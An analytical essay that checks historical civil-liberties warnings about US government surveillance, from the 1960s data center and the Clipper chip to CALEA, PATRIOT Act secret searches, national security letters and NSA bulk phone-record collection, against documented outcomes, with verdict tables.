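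Representative Cornelius Gallagher of New Jersey held hearings in July 1966. He accepted that the planners did not want dossiers, but he worried about "what an innocent statistical center could turn into" over the years, as pressure grew to add more information about individuals. In 1967 he listed five hazards: errors in the data, distortions from technical faults, misuse by staff, misuse by people with remote access, and breaches of confidentiality rules.

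Newspapers went much further. The New York Times wrote that the center would bring about "the Orwellian nightmare", and a North Carolina paper predicted that the computer would eventually hold every citizen's life history, including grades and personality traits. The sociologist Vance Packard was more modest at the hearings, guessing that an American Big Brother would be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency" rather than a power seeker.

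The planners were slow to take the warnings seriously. Dunn wrote in a 1966 memo that he didn't have "the foggiest idea" what had started the controversy, though he later called his brief treatment of privacy "a gigantic oversight". In 1967 he assured Congress that a statistical system would be much less tempting to use for intelligence than people supposed. In 1968 Herman Miller, who ran the Census Bureau's population division, argued that there had never been "a single scandal" over misuse of census records. He may well have believed it, since the bureau had no record of the 1943 disclosure. The memos documenting it were in the files of its parent, the Commerce Department.

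Officials promised to store only samples and summaries, drafted a bill that never reached Congress, and had stopped work on the center by 1970. The warnings were only part of the reason. The Census Bureau said in 1967 that it could not match most government records with the technology of the time, and the American Statistical Association thought the plan went "too far, too fast". Still, the repeated redesigns were mostly concessions to Gallagher and the press, so the critics deserve much of the credit.

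The controversy also drew attention to files that already existed. A Senate inquiry found 858 federal data banks with more than 1.25 billion records on individuals, and Congress passed the Privacy Act in 1974. The act requires agencies to announce their systems of personal records, gives people a right to see and correct their own files, and generally forbids agencies from sharing them without consent. The exceptions are broad. One lets an agency share records for any "routine use" that it has announced and that is compatible with the reason it collected them. Ozer (2025), in *Putting People Power into US Privacy Law*, counts this exception and weak enforcement among the act's "soft spots".

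### The data mergers of 2025 and 2026

In March 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to remove barriers to sharing data with one another. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team he had created that January, sought access to records at several agencies. A judge in Maryland restricted its access to the Social Security Administration, which holds salary details and medical information on nearly everyone in the country (Fortune, 2025). The Supreme Court lifted the restriction in June over the objections of its three liberal justices.

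In January 2026 the government conceded in court that DOGE associates may have improperly accessed sensitive Social Security data, according to Government Executive's *Appeals court clears the way for DOGE to access Social Security data* (2026). A divided appeals court nevertheless threw out a judge's limits on DOGE's access that April. The challengers had not shown that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without early relief, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOGE Limits on Social Security Data Access Vacated on Appeal* (2026). This finding is narrower than a ruling that the access was lawful.

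The government lost two other cases. One concerned SAVE, a system for checking immigration status that the administration rebuilt in 2025 to check any American's citizenship. Several states ran their entire voter lists through it, and it wrongly flagged some foreign-born citizens as possible noncitizens. In June 2026 Judge Sparkle Sooknanan ruled the overhaul unlawful (Joffe-Block 2026, *A federal judge finds a Trump data system to verify voters is unlawful*). She wrote that the government had "knowingly trampled on the privacy rights of American citizens". An appeals court refused to suspend her ruling before the midterm elections (EPIC, *Appeals Court Rejects Trump Administration Effort to Reinstate SAVE Voter Purge Database*).

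In the other case, the Internal Revenue Service had shared thousands of taxpayers' addresses with immigration authorities, and in September 2026 an appeals court upheld an order blocking the policy (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). The decision was unanimous (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*).

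It's debatable whether the 1960s critics averted the danger or only postponed it. Nobody built the center, so it never produced the harms that Gallagher listed. But agencies kept collecting records, and better computers made a central building unnecessary. Look magazine observed in 1968 that agencies able to match one another's files effectively had a data center already. At least one of Gallagher's five hazards, errors in the data, later affected voters through SAVE.

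However, the critics left behind a law that people could use in court, and judges stopped two of the mergers within about a year and a half. The critics seem to have prevented the center from being built and postponed the merging of records. The verdict below applies to the center. If Gallagher was warning about merged records in general, the verdict would be "partly confirmed".

### The Clipper chip

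In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which the NSA had designed to encrypt telephone calls while leaving the police a way to listen. Each chip had its own key, and two federal agencies would each hold half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing a key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Investigators with legal authority to tap the line could record the block, obtain both halves of the chip's key and decrypt the conversation.

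Opponents mainly feared that officials or thieves might misuse the stored keys, that the government might later outlaw other encryption, and that the secret cipher might contain a backdoor for the NSA. The administration replied that the chip was voluntary and that the agencies would release keys only to people with legal authority.

The fear of a hidden entrance did not come true. Cryptographers have found none since the government published the cipher in 1998. The other two fears were never really tested because hardly anyone bought the chip. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed in 1994 that users could lock the police out by forging the block of data, and the encryption would still work. Manufacturers doubted that foreigners would buy telephones that the US government could unlock, and anyone could get strong encryption software free. By 1996 the administration had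 moved on to other plans for storing keys, and those failed as well.

The Clipper chip doesn't fit the panic cycle, because the public never came to like it. It's harder to tell how much the warnings mattered. The chip was flawed and had no foreign market, so it might have failed without any protest, but the protest made it harder to force on anyone.

### Phone networks built for wiretaps

In October 1994 Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), after the FBI complained that digital switches and mobile phones were making court-ordered wiretaps harder. CALEA requires phone companies to design their networks so they can pick out a suspect's calls and deliver them to investigators. As a safeguard, a company employee has to activate each tap.

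One of the earliest warnings came from inside the government, in a 1992 memo from the General Services Administration, which bought telephone service for federal agencies. The agency objected to an early draft of the FBI's plan and warned that the plan would make it easier for criminals, terrorists, foreign spies and hackers to break into the phone network. A campaign group obtained the memo and published it in January 1993.

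In the first famous example of this danger, intruders listened to about 100 mobile phones on Vodafone's Greek network, including the prime minister's, from 2004 to early 2005. The network's Ericsson switches contained software for lawful wiretaps, which Vodafone was not yet using. The intruders secretly activated it and had copies of the calls sent to their own phones. The Greek government told the public in February 2006. Greek prosecutors later suspected American intelligence, but no court has convicted anyone. CALEA did not apply in Greece, so the affair is evidence of what can go wrong with this type of technology, but not of how well the American law worked.

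The American case became public in October 2024, when The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had breached several US phone companies and may have reached the systems that handle court-ordered wiretaps. The following month, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency confirmed that the hackers had copied some information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The hackers had also stolen call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. That December, officials advised Americans to use encrypted messaging, three decades after the government had promoted a chip that would let it unlock encrypted calls.

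The memo anticipated spies like these, but it is less clear that CALEA gave them access. The hackers exploited ordinary weaknesses in network equipment and might have stolen call records even without the law. The wiretap systems gave them more to steal, since a foreign government can use a list of wiretap targets to learn which of its agents the FBI is watching.

A count of official abuses can easily miss this kind of harm, because no American official had to break a rule for the warning to come true. The people under surveillance included senior politicians.

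Other fears about CALEA did not come true. In 1995 the FBI asked for enough capacity to monitor as many as 1 percent of the lines in some busy areas at once, and critics took this as preparation for mass wiretapping. The FBI scaled back the request, and criminal wiretap orders never exceeded 4,148 a year. FBI Director Louis Freeh had assured Congress in 1994 that the bill was about telephone calls, not the internet, but in 2005 federal regulators extended the law to broadband providers and many internet phone services.

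### Verdicts

The table scores the 1992 memo and Gallagher's statements about the data center. For Clipper and the 1995 capacity plan, it scores the main public objections of the time rather than a single text, so those verdicts are less exact. Gallagher's five hazards count as one claim because they all depended on the same project. Tobey gets no score because he objected to questions without predicting a misuse. The table also leaves out the newspapers' visions of totalitarian rule, which did not come true.

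| Date | Speaker | Claim | Official assurance | Outcome | Documented | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Gallagher | A statistical center will turn into a store of personal files | Little temptation to use it for intelligence | No center, though agencies later merged files | By 1970 | Averted |
| 1967 | Gallagher | The center will bring errors, faults, misuse and broken confidentiality | Same | No center | By 1970 | Averted |
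| 1992 | General Services Administration | Built-in wiretap access will help criminals, terrorists, spies and hackers | A company employee must activate each tap | Chinese hackers copied wiretap information; CALEA's role in the breach is unclear | 2024 | Partly confirmed |
| 1993–94 | Clipper's opponents | Officials or thieves will misuse stored keys | Release only with legal authority | Hardly anyone used the chip | By 1996 | Averted |
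| 1993–94 | Clipper's opponents | The government will outlaw other encryption | Use is voluntary | No ban | By 1996 | Averted |
| 1993–94 | Clipper's opponents | The secret cipher may hide an entrance for the NSA | The cipher is sound | No entrance found after publication | None | Not confirmed |
| 1995 | Critics of the FBI's capacity plan | The FBI is preparing for mass wiretapping | None | At most 4,148 reported criminal orders a year | Yearly | Not confirmed |
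| 1929 | Congress | Assurance: nobody will use census answers against the people who gave them | n/a | The army used them to plan the internment | 1943 | Not confirmed |
| 1960–2000 | Census Bureau | Assurance: it never gave names of Japanese Americans to other agencies | n/a | It gave the Secret Service a list in 1943 | 2007 | Not confirmed |
| 1994 | Freeh | Assurance: CALEA is about phone calls, not the internet | n/a | Regulators extended it to broadband | 2005 | Not confirmed |

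## PATRIOT Act searches and records demands, 2001 to 2024

President George W. Bush signed the PATRIOT Act on October 26, 2001, 45 days after the September 11 attacks. The Senate had approved it by 98 votes to 1. The lone opponent was Russ Feingold, a Wisconsin Democrat who chaired the subcommittee on the Constitution. Feingold (2001), in *Statement Of U.S. Senator Russ Feingold On The Anti-Terrorism Bill*, reminded his colleagues of the surveillance of Martin Luther King Jr. and quoted Brandeis's forecast about secret drawers. He accepted many parts of the bill, such as letting agents seize voicemail with a warrant. His objections were specific enough to check:

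- Agents will be able to search homes and offices secretly in any federal criminal case, not only in terrorism cases.
- They will be able to avoid giving notice "in virtually every case".
- They may never tell the owner about the search.
- Employers, libraries and schools might let the police monitor a computer user without a warrant, for example an employee who shops for Christmas gifts at work.
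- The FBI will use the 1978 surveillance act as much as it can, even for investigations that are mainly criminal.
- The government will be able to collect business records on "virtually anyone".
- Those records will include what people borrow from libraries and what their doctors write about them.

The second founding document is *Unpatriotic Acts* (Beeson and Jaffer, 2003), a July 2003 report from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). It focuses on Section 215 of the act, which let the FBI ask the FISA court for an order requiring the recipient to hand over "any tangible things". Until then, such orders had covered only a few kinds of business, such as hotels and car rental companies. Under Section 215, the FBI had to state only that it wanted the items for an authorized investigation, and the recipient could not tell anyone about the order.

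Beeson and Jaffer warned that the FBI could demand lists of a website's visitors, an advocacy group's members or a mosque's worshippers. They saw "a real danger" that the FBI would use this power to silence dissenters, and had "little doubt" that it was already using the power disproportionately against minorities and immigrants. They also argued that nobody should trust the FBI to police its own use of national security letters, and that agents might be sending them to libraries.

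### Secret searches

Officers who search a house normally show the owner a warrant or leave a copy behind, which gives the owner a chance to point out mistakes. With a delayed-notice, or "sneak and peek," warrant, agents enter and look around while the owner is out, and the owner learns of the search weeks or months later. If the judge agrees, agents can also take evidence, and they sometimes stage a burglary to explain what is missing. Witmer-Rich noted in *The Rapid Rise of Delayed Notice Searches* (2014) that a drug dealer might take revenge on a rival for a burglary the police had staged.

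Judges had allowed a few searches with delayed notice since the 1980s, so Senator Orrin Hatch was partly right when he said that the bill "simply codifies and clarifies the practice". But courts had applied different standards. One federal appeals court had required investigators to show that secrecy was necessary, while another had asked only for a good reason. Congress chose the looser approach, which lets a judge postpone notice if there is reasonable cause to believe that giving it may, for example, seriously jeopardize an investigation.

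Feingold could easily predict that the power would cover ordinary crime, because the bill didn't limit the type of offense. But it was unclear how agents would use it, because the Justice Department had presented it as a tool against terrorism. The first good evidence covers March to September 2006, when federal judges granted 87 delayed-notice warrants, including 65 for drug cases and none for terrorism.

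The numbers then grew very quickly. The table shows how many warrants judges granted in selected fiscal years.

| 2002 | 2004 | 2006 | 2008 | 2010 | 2012 | 2017 | 2020 | 2021 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 61 | 174 | 760 | 2,379 | 5,601 | 14,244 | 19,462 | 19,614 | 16,914 |

The figures through 2012 come from Witmer-Rich, whose figures through 2006 are estimates. Later figures come from the U.S. Courts' *Delayed-Notice Search Warrant Report* for 2017 and for fiscal 2020, 2021 and 2023. Drug cases accounted for 71 percent of the warrants in 2020 and 72 percent in 2023.

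Most people who have seen such figures saw a version from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. Mother Jones' *PATRIOT Act Warrants Used More For Drugs Than For Terrorism* (2014) reprinted the EFF's tally of 47 requests from 2001 to 2003, 3,970 in 2010 and 11,129 in 2013. Only 51 of the 2013 requests concerned terrorism, according to Common Dreams (2014). Techdirt's *FBI's Use Of 'Sneak And Peek' Warrants Still Steadily Increasing* put agents' use of these warrants at more than 30 times a day.

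EFF's yearly totals appear to overstate the number of searches by including requests to extend the secrecy of earlier ones. Its 2012 figure, 10,183, is exactly the sum of 5,606 applications for warrants and 4,577 for extensions.

The law professor Orin Kerr explained a bigger problem with all the recent counts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Why the EFF -- and then others -- probably misunderstood the numbers*. The courts count every warrant with postponed notice, including warrants to read email, follow a car by GPS or locate a phone. Before the PATRIOT Act, the FBI routinely got email with a subpoena and attached trackers to cars without asking a judge. Once it needed warrants to do this, the count would have risen even if agents had entered no more houses than before. Some of the increase may therefore reflect stronger privacy protection.

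Witmer-Rich reached the same conclusion and called the reporting requirement broken. Feingold had proposed the requirement so that the public could see how often agents searched in secret, and Congress adopted it in its 2005 renewal bill, but the public still can't tell how often this happens. The 2006 figures are better evidence for Feingold's warning than the much larger recent ones, because the 2006 count probably consisted mostly of physical searches.

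The evidence on notice is mixed. Judges refused 39 of 14,216 applications to delay notice from 2006 to 2012, and 73 of 16,987 in fiscal 2023, so agents who ask for secrecy nearly always get it. But nobody publishes how many searches agents carry out with immediate notice, so the claim about "virtually every case" remains unproven. Feingold's fear that agents might never tell the owner looks exaggerated. The law requires agents to notify the owner eventually, and the longest delay reported through 2012 was 455 days.

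### National security letters

The FBI can use a national security letter, which needs no judge's approval, to obtain the numbers someone called, the addresses they emailed, and their bank and credit records, but not the content of their messages. Before 2001, the records had to concern a foreign power or its agent, and a senior official at headquarters had to sign the letter. The PATRIOT Act required only that the records be relevant to a terrorism or espionage investigation, so agents could request the records of people who weren't suspected of anything. It also let the heads of the FBI's 56 field offices sign the letters.

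The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Use of National Security Letters* (2007), an audit that Congress ordered in 2006, reported that the FBI made about 8,500 requests in these letters in 2000 and 143,074 from 2003 through 2005. One letter can contain many requests. In a single investigation, the FBI used nine letters to request information on 11,100 telephone numbers. Over the three years, the share of requests from investigations of Americans and permanent residents rose from about 39 percent to about 53 percent.

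The inspectors read 293 letters in 77 case files at four field offices. They found 22 possible violations that the FBI had not reported to its own lawyers or to the president's intelligence oversight board. FBI staff nationwide had reported only 26 in three years, during which the bureau issued about 44,000 letters.

Twenty-two possible violations in 293 letters is a rate of about 7.5 percent, a rare estimate of how often the letters were misused. At the same rate, 44,000 letters would include about 3,300 possible violations. That figure is only a rough illustration, because the inspectors did not choose the files at random and some violations may have been the recipients' fault.

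Many of the FBI's self-reported errors were small, such as an agent mistyping a telephone number or a company sending more than agents had asked for. Others showed that agents did not know the rules. One office asked for a full credit report in a spying case, although the law allows that only in terrorism cases. On nine occasions, a telephone company employee handed over records without a letter. The inspectors found no deliberate lawbreaking among these 26 cases.

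Congress had been receiving figures that were too low. The FBI's database was missing about 8,850 requests, or 6 percent of the total, and staff had entered almost 4,600 requests too late for the reports to Congress. The Justice Department's first public report listed only 9,254 requests for 2005, about a fifth of the 47,000 in the FBI's data, because the law let the department leave out several categories.

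The worst conduct involved "exigent letters", which had no basis in the surveillance statutes. A unit at FBI headquarters sent them to three telephone companies, claiming an emergency and usually promising that a subpoena would follow. Often there was no emergency and nobody had requested a subpoena. In a 2010 follow-up, the inspector general counted 722 such letters from 2003 to 2006, covering more than 2,000 telephone numbers. Agents had also asked for records by email, by telephone and on sticky notes.

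The FBI used an exigent letter to obtain the calling records of Washington Post and New York Times reporters in Indonesia during a 2004 leak investigation. It did so without the attorney general's approval, which Justice Department rules require for reporters' records, and Director Robert Mueller apologized to both newspapers in 2008. The agents were trying to find the reporters' source rather than punish the reporters, but they took the records because of the reporters' journalism. That makes this the closest case to political targeting in the FBI's documented use of these demands.

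The inspector general's 2008 follow-up covered 2006, when FBI staff reported 84 possible violations, more than three times as many as in the previous three years combined. The increase doesn't show that their conduct had become worse, because the first audit was under way for much of that year and people who expect an audit tend to report more. This is an example of detection bias, in which the number of known abuses depends on how hard anyone looks.

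The exigent letters became public about four years after their use began, compared with a median of 15 years for the programs that the Church Committee examined. The letters came to light sooner mainly because Congress ordered a review of the files.

The FBI still relies on national security letters. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, shows 8,865 to 11,158 letters a year from 2023 to 2025, with roughly 29,000 to 37,000 requests in them each year. No comparable public audit shows how many of these broke the rules.

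### The library dispute

Librarians had a reason to worry about Section 215. From at least the early 1960s until the late 1980s, FBI agents had asked them to help catch Soviet spies. Paula Kaufman, a library director at Columbia University, exposed the program in 1987. According to Beeson and Jaffer, the bureau admitted the next year that it had requested the borrowing records of people "with Eastern European or Russian-sounding names".

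In an October 2002 survey, 178 of 1,505 public libraries said the FBI had visited them, either since the September 11 attacks or before them. A Justice Department official put the number of contacts at about 50. Neither figure shows which power the agents used, if any. An agent can ask a librarian for help, and prosecutors could subpoena library records long before 2001.

Justice Department spokesman Mark Corallo called the librarians' opposition "absurd". He told newspapers that the FBI could not use Section 215 on US citizens, and that agents first had to convince a judge that the person was a terrorist or a spy. Both statements were wrong. The section allowed investigations of citizens as long as their speech or religion was not the only reason. In a memo from the day the act became law, the FBI told its field offices that they needed to show only that the records were relevant.

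In September 2003 Attorney General John Ashcroft dismissed the fears as "baseless hysteria". A few days later he declassified the fact that the FBI had never used Section 215. This undercut part of the ACLU's case, because Beeson and Jaffer had written in July that the section had "put FBI agents back in the stacks" and that the bureau was using it disproportionately against minorities. Secrecy helps to explain the mistake, since the department had released a list of occasions with almost everything blacked out. The FISA court did not approve the first order until 2004.

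In July 2005 FBI agents delivered a national security letter to Library Connection, a consortium that ran computer systems for more than two dozen Connecticut libraries. The agents wanted to know who had used a library computer during a 45-minute period that February. Four librarians sued. A gag order barred them from identifying themselves while Congress debated whether to renew the PATRIOT Act, so they could not tell lawmakers that the FBI had demanded library records. The government stopped defending the gag in April 2006, a few weeks after the renewal became law, and withdrew the demand that June.

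The FBI did seek library records, but with a different power from the one most librarians feared. Beeson and Jaffer identified that power, the national security letter, in a short sidebar that drew much less attention than their argument about Section 215. The FBI also sought library records on a much smaller scale than the campaign against the act suggested. Library Connection is the only library organization whose fight over such a letter became widely known in those years, although gag orders could have hidden others. A 2007 review by the inspector general found no Section 215 order for library records through 2005.

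Ashcroft's assurance was more accurate than most. His figure of zero was correct, and no evidence has emerged that the FBI monitored what Americans read. But he overstated his case by calling the fear "baseless", since it came true on a small scale less than two years later.

### "Not one verified case"

On April 27, 2005, with parts of the act due to expire, Attorney General Alberto Gonzales told the Senate Intelligence Committee that there had "not been one verified case" of civil liberties abuse under it. In July 2007 The Washington Post reported that, six days before he testified, the FBI had sent him a report about agents who had obtained personal information they had no right to. He had received at least half a dozen reports of legal or procedural violations in the three months before his testimony. The Post relied on FBI documents that EFF had obtained through a lawsuit, and the documents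 do not prove that he read the reports.

Gonzales later explained that by "abuse" he had meant deliberate misuse, not mistakes. The FBI applied a similar standard to its own letters in 2007. His statement may have been accurate by that standard, but it was inaccurate if "abuse" includes all rule-breaking.

The word "verified" also made the claim easier to defend. No outside inspector had audited the letters by April 2005, so hardly anyone could have verified an abuse.

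### Intelligence powers in criminal cases

Before 2001, the FBI could use the 1978 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) only if foreign intelligence was the main purpose of an investigation. The PATRIOT Act changed this to "a significant purpose", and Feingold predicted that agents would take full advantage of the looser standard. The FISA court approved 934 applications in 2001 and 2,370 in 2007. Much of the increase probably came from more terrorism investigations, which would also have qualified under the old rule. The totals don't show how many cases were mainly criminal.

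In 2004 the FBI wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, an innocent Oregon lawyer and convert to Islam. Agents secretly searched his home under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, and the government then jailed him for two weeks. It apologized in 2006 and paid him $2 million. The main failure was the fingerprint match, and the rule in force before the PATRIOT Act might not have prevented the searches.

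### How the record looked in October 2009

In October 2009, as Congress considered another renewal, the Los Angeles Times asked two policy analysts, Sanchez and McNeill, whether the critics' fears had come true. In *Have any Patriot Act horror stories come true?*, they drew opposite conclusions from many of the same facts.

Julian Sanchez of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cited the inspector general's findings of "endemic misuse" of national security letters, the false emergencies, and a case in which the FBI used the letters to get records after a judge had refused a court order on First Amendment grounds. He worried less about spying on average Americans than about the power that stored information gives officials over reporters, activists and senators. He thought any deliberate abuses would probably stay hidden for decades.

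Jena Baker McNeill of the conservative Heritage Foundation replied that abuse means going outside the law, and that using a power as Congress intended is not abuse. She treated sloppiness as a problem that existing safeguards could fix. She also pointed out that the FBI had used the business records provision, Section 215, only 250 times since 2001, and that the courts had struck down almost nothing in the act.

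McNeill's second point was questionable even then. In Mayfield's lawsuit, a federal judge in Oregon had ruled in 2007 that two of the act's changes to the 1978 law were unconstitutional, although an appeals court threw out that ruling in December 2009.

Her count of 250 uses was more misleading than either of them could have known from public sources. Some of those orders were for the phone records of millions of people, in a program that stayed secret until June 2013. The number of orders is a very poor measure of how many people they affect. ODNI reported that three business records orders in 2025 brought in 268,369 phone numbers, email addresses and similar identifiers.

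Sanchez was too pessimistic about the delay, at least for that program, which became public less than four years after the debate. People still dispute whether it was the kind of deliberate abuse he had in mind.

How accurate these warnings look also depends on when they are judged. In October 2009, no public evidence showed that the FBI had used Section 215 to collect records on "virtually anyone" or to find out who had visited a website. A fair scorer would have marked both warnings "not confirmed". The first now counts as confirmed and the second as partly confirmed.

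### Feared uses that nobody has documented

The only evidence on websites is a 2019 order under Section 215. The director of national intelligence disclosed in 2020 that it had produced a log of which computers in a foreign country had visited one American web page. The method was the one the ACLU had described, although the FBI was not collecting a list of American readers.

No public evidence shows that the FBI used Section 215 to get the membership list of an advocacy group, a list of a mosque's worshippers, genetic data or a diary from someone's home. No one has documented an order meant to silence a dissenter either. The refusal that Sanchez mentioned suggests that agents sometimes came close to investigating protected speech or religion, but the public doesn't know whom they were investigating or why.

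Feingold was also describing what a loosely worded clause might allow when he gave the example of the employee who shops for gifts at work. No known case fits that example.

The absence of reported cases carries a fair amount of weight for Section 215, because the inspector general reviewed the FBI's use of the section several times, beginning in 2007, and had access to classified files. It carries less weight for computer monitoring, because the police need only the owner's consent, and such an arrangement may leave few court records.

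Some of these uses have been harder since March 2020, when the PATRIOT Act's version of Section 215 lapsed for most new investigations and the narrower rule about hotels, transport companies, storage facilities and car rentals returned. Congress let it expire during a dispute over broader changes to surveillance law, so the ACLU's warnings don't count as "averted". By then the power had been in force for more than 18 years, long enough to test the warnings.

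### Verdicts

The table leaves out claims about whether the act was constitutional and Feingold's warnings about detaining and deporting immigrants, which did not concern surveillance.

| Date | Speaker | Claim | Official assurance | Outcome | Documented | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | Feingold | Secret searches will serve ordinary criminal cases | A vital tool against terrorism | In 2006, 65 of 87 warrants were for drugs and none for terrorism | By 2008 | Confirmed |
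| 2001 | Feingold | Agents can avoid giving notice in virtually every case | The act only codifies existing practice | Judges refuse under 1 percent of requests, but nobody counts searches with notice | By 2014 | Partly confirmed |
| 2001 | Feingold | Agents may never tell the owner | None | The law requires notice; longest reported delay 455 days | By 2014 | Not confirmed |
| 2001 | Feingold | Employers and libraries will let police monitor computer users without a warrant | None | No known case | None | Not confirmed |
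| 2001 | Feingold | The FBI will use the 1978 act as much as it can, even for crime | None | Approved applications more than doubled, partly because of terrorism cases | Yearly | Partly confirmed |
| 2001 | Feingold | The government can collect records on virtually anyone | Only for spies and terrorists | Phone records of millions of people | 2013 | Confirmed |
| 2001 | Feingold | Section 215 will reach library and medical records | "Baseless hysteria" | No such order made public | None | Not confirmed |
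| 2003 | ACLU | Section 215 can produce lists of website visitors, members or worshippers | Only for spies and terrorists | One log of foreign visitors to a web page | 2020 | Partly confirmed |
| 2003 | ACLU | The FBI may use Section 215 to silence dissenters | Same | No known case | None | Not confirmed |
| 2003 | ACLU | The FBI is already using Section 215 disproportionately against minorities | None | It had not yet used the section | 2003 | Not confirmed |
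| 2003 | ACLU | The FBI cannot police its own use of national security letters | None | 22 unreported possible violations in 293 letters, and 722 exigent letters | 2007–10 | Confirmed |
| 2003 | ACLU | The FBI may send national security letters to libraries | "Baseless hysteria" | One widely known letter, later withdrawn | 2005–06 | Partly confirmed |
| 2002–03 | Corallo | Assurance: Section 215 does not apply to citizens and requires proof that the target is a spy or terrorist | n/a | The statute and an FBI memo contradicted him | 2003 | Not confirmed |
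| 2003 | Ashcroft | Assurance: the FBI has never used Section 215 | n/a | First order in 2004 | 2007 | Confirmed |
| 2003 | Ashcroft | Assurance: fears about libraries are baseless | n/a | No monitoring of reading documented, but one letter sought a library's computer records | 2005–06 | Partly confirmed |
| 2005 | Gonzales | Assurance: not one verified case of civil liberties abuse | n/a | The FBI had already sent him reports of violations | 2007 | Not confirmed |

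## Bulk collection of phone records, 2001 to 2020

The phone program behind some of McNeill's 250 business records orders began in October 2001 without a court order. That month President Bush secretly authorized the NSA to intercept certain international calls and emails without a warrant, and to collect telephone and internet metadata in bulk. He declared that the September 11 attacks had created an extraordinary emergency, and he renewed the authorization every month or two until 2007. This history comes from the *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programs and whose members had access to classified files.

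### The warrantless program

In April 2004 Bush told an audience in Buffalo that "a wiretap requires a court order" and that nothing had changed. By then the NSA had been wiretapping without court orders for two and a half years. The New York Times exposed the wiretapping in December 2005, after holding the story for about a year at the White House's request. Bush confirmed it and argued that his powers as commander in chief allowed it. Appeals courts later dismissed the main challenges on procedural grounds, without deciding whether he was right.

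USA Today, not the Times, reported the bulk collection of phone records in May 2006. Two of the three phone companies it named denied taking part, the newspaper conceded that it could not confirm their role, and officials did not confirm any of the story. The detection delay was about four years for the wiretapping. For the phone records, it was under five years if the USA Today story counts and nearly 12 if only confirmed exposure counts.

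The 2005 story also alarmed the phone companies that were supplying the records. Government lawyers looked for a way to use a court order to compel the companies to cooperate, and they settled on Section 215.

### How every call became "relevant"

*A Patriot Act History Lesson* recounts that in February 2006, as Congress debated renewing Section 215, critics led by Feingold warned of "fishing expeditions" and their colleagues scoffed. The version that became law in March required "reasonable grounds to believe" that the items sought were relevant to an authorized investigation. Nobody mentioned in the public debate that the government planned to use the section for the phone program.

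That May, the government's lawyers presented their theory of relevance to the FISA court:

1. Terrorists' calls are somewhere among the billions of calls on American networks, but nobody knows which calls they are.
2. Analysts can find them by starting with a suspicious number and tracing who called whom.
3. Tracing works only if the NSA has already stored the records in bulk.
4. All the records are therefore relevant, because the method needs all of them, even though most have nothing to do with terrorism.

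The lawyers relied heavily on a 2004 decision in which Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly let the NSA collect internet metadata in bulk under another part of the 1978 surveillance act. Her order covered only channels that were relatively likely to carry terrorists' messages. The phone request had no such limit, and the lawyers did not discuss the difference in their memo.

Judge Malcolm Howard approved the request on May 24, 2006, in a ten-page order that did not explain his legal reasoning. No FISA court judge wrote an opinion justifying the phone program until August 2013, after it had leaked. The order required phone companies to send the NSA their new records every day for about 90 days, and judges kept renewing it. The NSA could keep the records for five years. Analysts could search them using a phone number only if they had "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was linked to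 a terrorist group.

The fourth step is the weak one because, by the same logic, everyone's bank or medical records would be relevant as soon as an agency had a method that needed all of them. Congress had added the word "relevant" as a limit, but under this theory it limited very little.

### What two and three hops reach

Analysts searched the records by "contact chaining", starting with an approved number called a seed. The first hop included every number in contact with the seed, the second hop every number in contact with those, and the third hop repeated the step. If each number has *c* new contacts, the third hop adds *c* × *c* × *c* numbers.

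| New contacts per number | First hop | Second hop | Third hop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 40 | 1,600 | 64,000 |
| 75 | 75 | 5,625 | 421,875 |
| 150 | 150 | 22,500 | 3,375,000 |

The middle row is the board's own example. The figures count phone numbers rather than people, and they are too high where contacts overlap, as friends' contacts usually do. But 75 contacts may be too few. After Congress limited the NSA to two hops in 2015, the intelligence agencies reported that orders for just 11 targets in 2018 produced records involving about 19 million phone numbers.

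The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012, a figure officials often cited. The board calculated that 300 seeds would reach more than 120 million phone numbers at three hops. From late 2012 the FISA court let the NSA run these searches automatically and keep the results in a separate database, the "corporate store". Analysts could search it for any valid foreign-intelligence purpose, without suspecting anyone of terrorism, and the court's orders did not require the NSA to log those searches. Litt's statement that the government looked at only "a tiny fraction" of the records gives little indication of how many people a search could reach.

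### The violations of 2006 to 2009

The NSA broke the court's main rule every day for more than two years. An automated system compared incoming phone records with an "alert list" of numbers that interested analysts. In January 2009 the list held nearly 18,000 numbers, of which fewer than 2,000 had passed the court's suspicion test. The NSA had built the list before the court imposed its rules and kept using it afterward, while officials swore to the court that the agency was following the rules.

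Justice Department lawyers discovered the problem after an NSA briefing and reported it. The NSA said it had thought the rules covered only "archived" records, not those still arriving. Judge Reggie Walton wrote that this "strains credulity". The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, gave the more believable explanation that no single person had fully understood how the system worked.

Over five days in April 2008, 31 NSA analysts searched the phone records without realizing it. The agency changed its software and retrained them, but two analysts then mistakenly searched using 280 foreign numbers that nobody had approved. The NSA also put search results containing information about Americans into a database that other agencies could open.

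In March 2009 Walton wrote that he no longer had confidence in the government's efforts to comply, and he made the NSA ask the court's permission for each number it wanted to search. He lifted that requirement in September. The public learned of the violations four years later, when the government declassified his orders in response to a lawsuit.

The board found no significant intentional misuse in any of this, but the conduct still broke the rules. Nearly 90 percent of the numbers on the alert list lacked approval, compared with possible violations in about 7.5 percent of the national security letters that inspectors sampled. The two rates are not strictly comparable, because the alert list ran automatically and most matches probably led nowhere. The NSA reviewed the 275 reports it had sent to other agencies and found none that resulted from a search on an unapproved number, though it was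 checking its own work.

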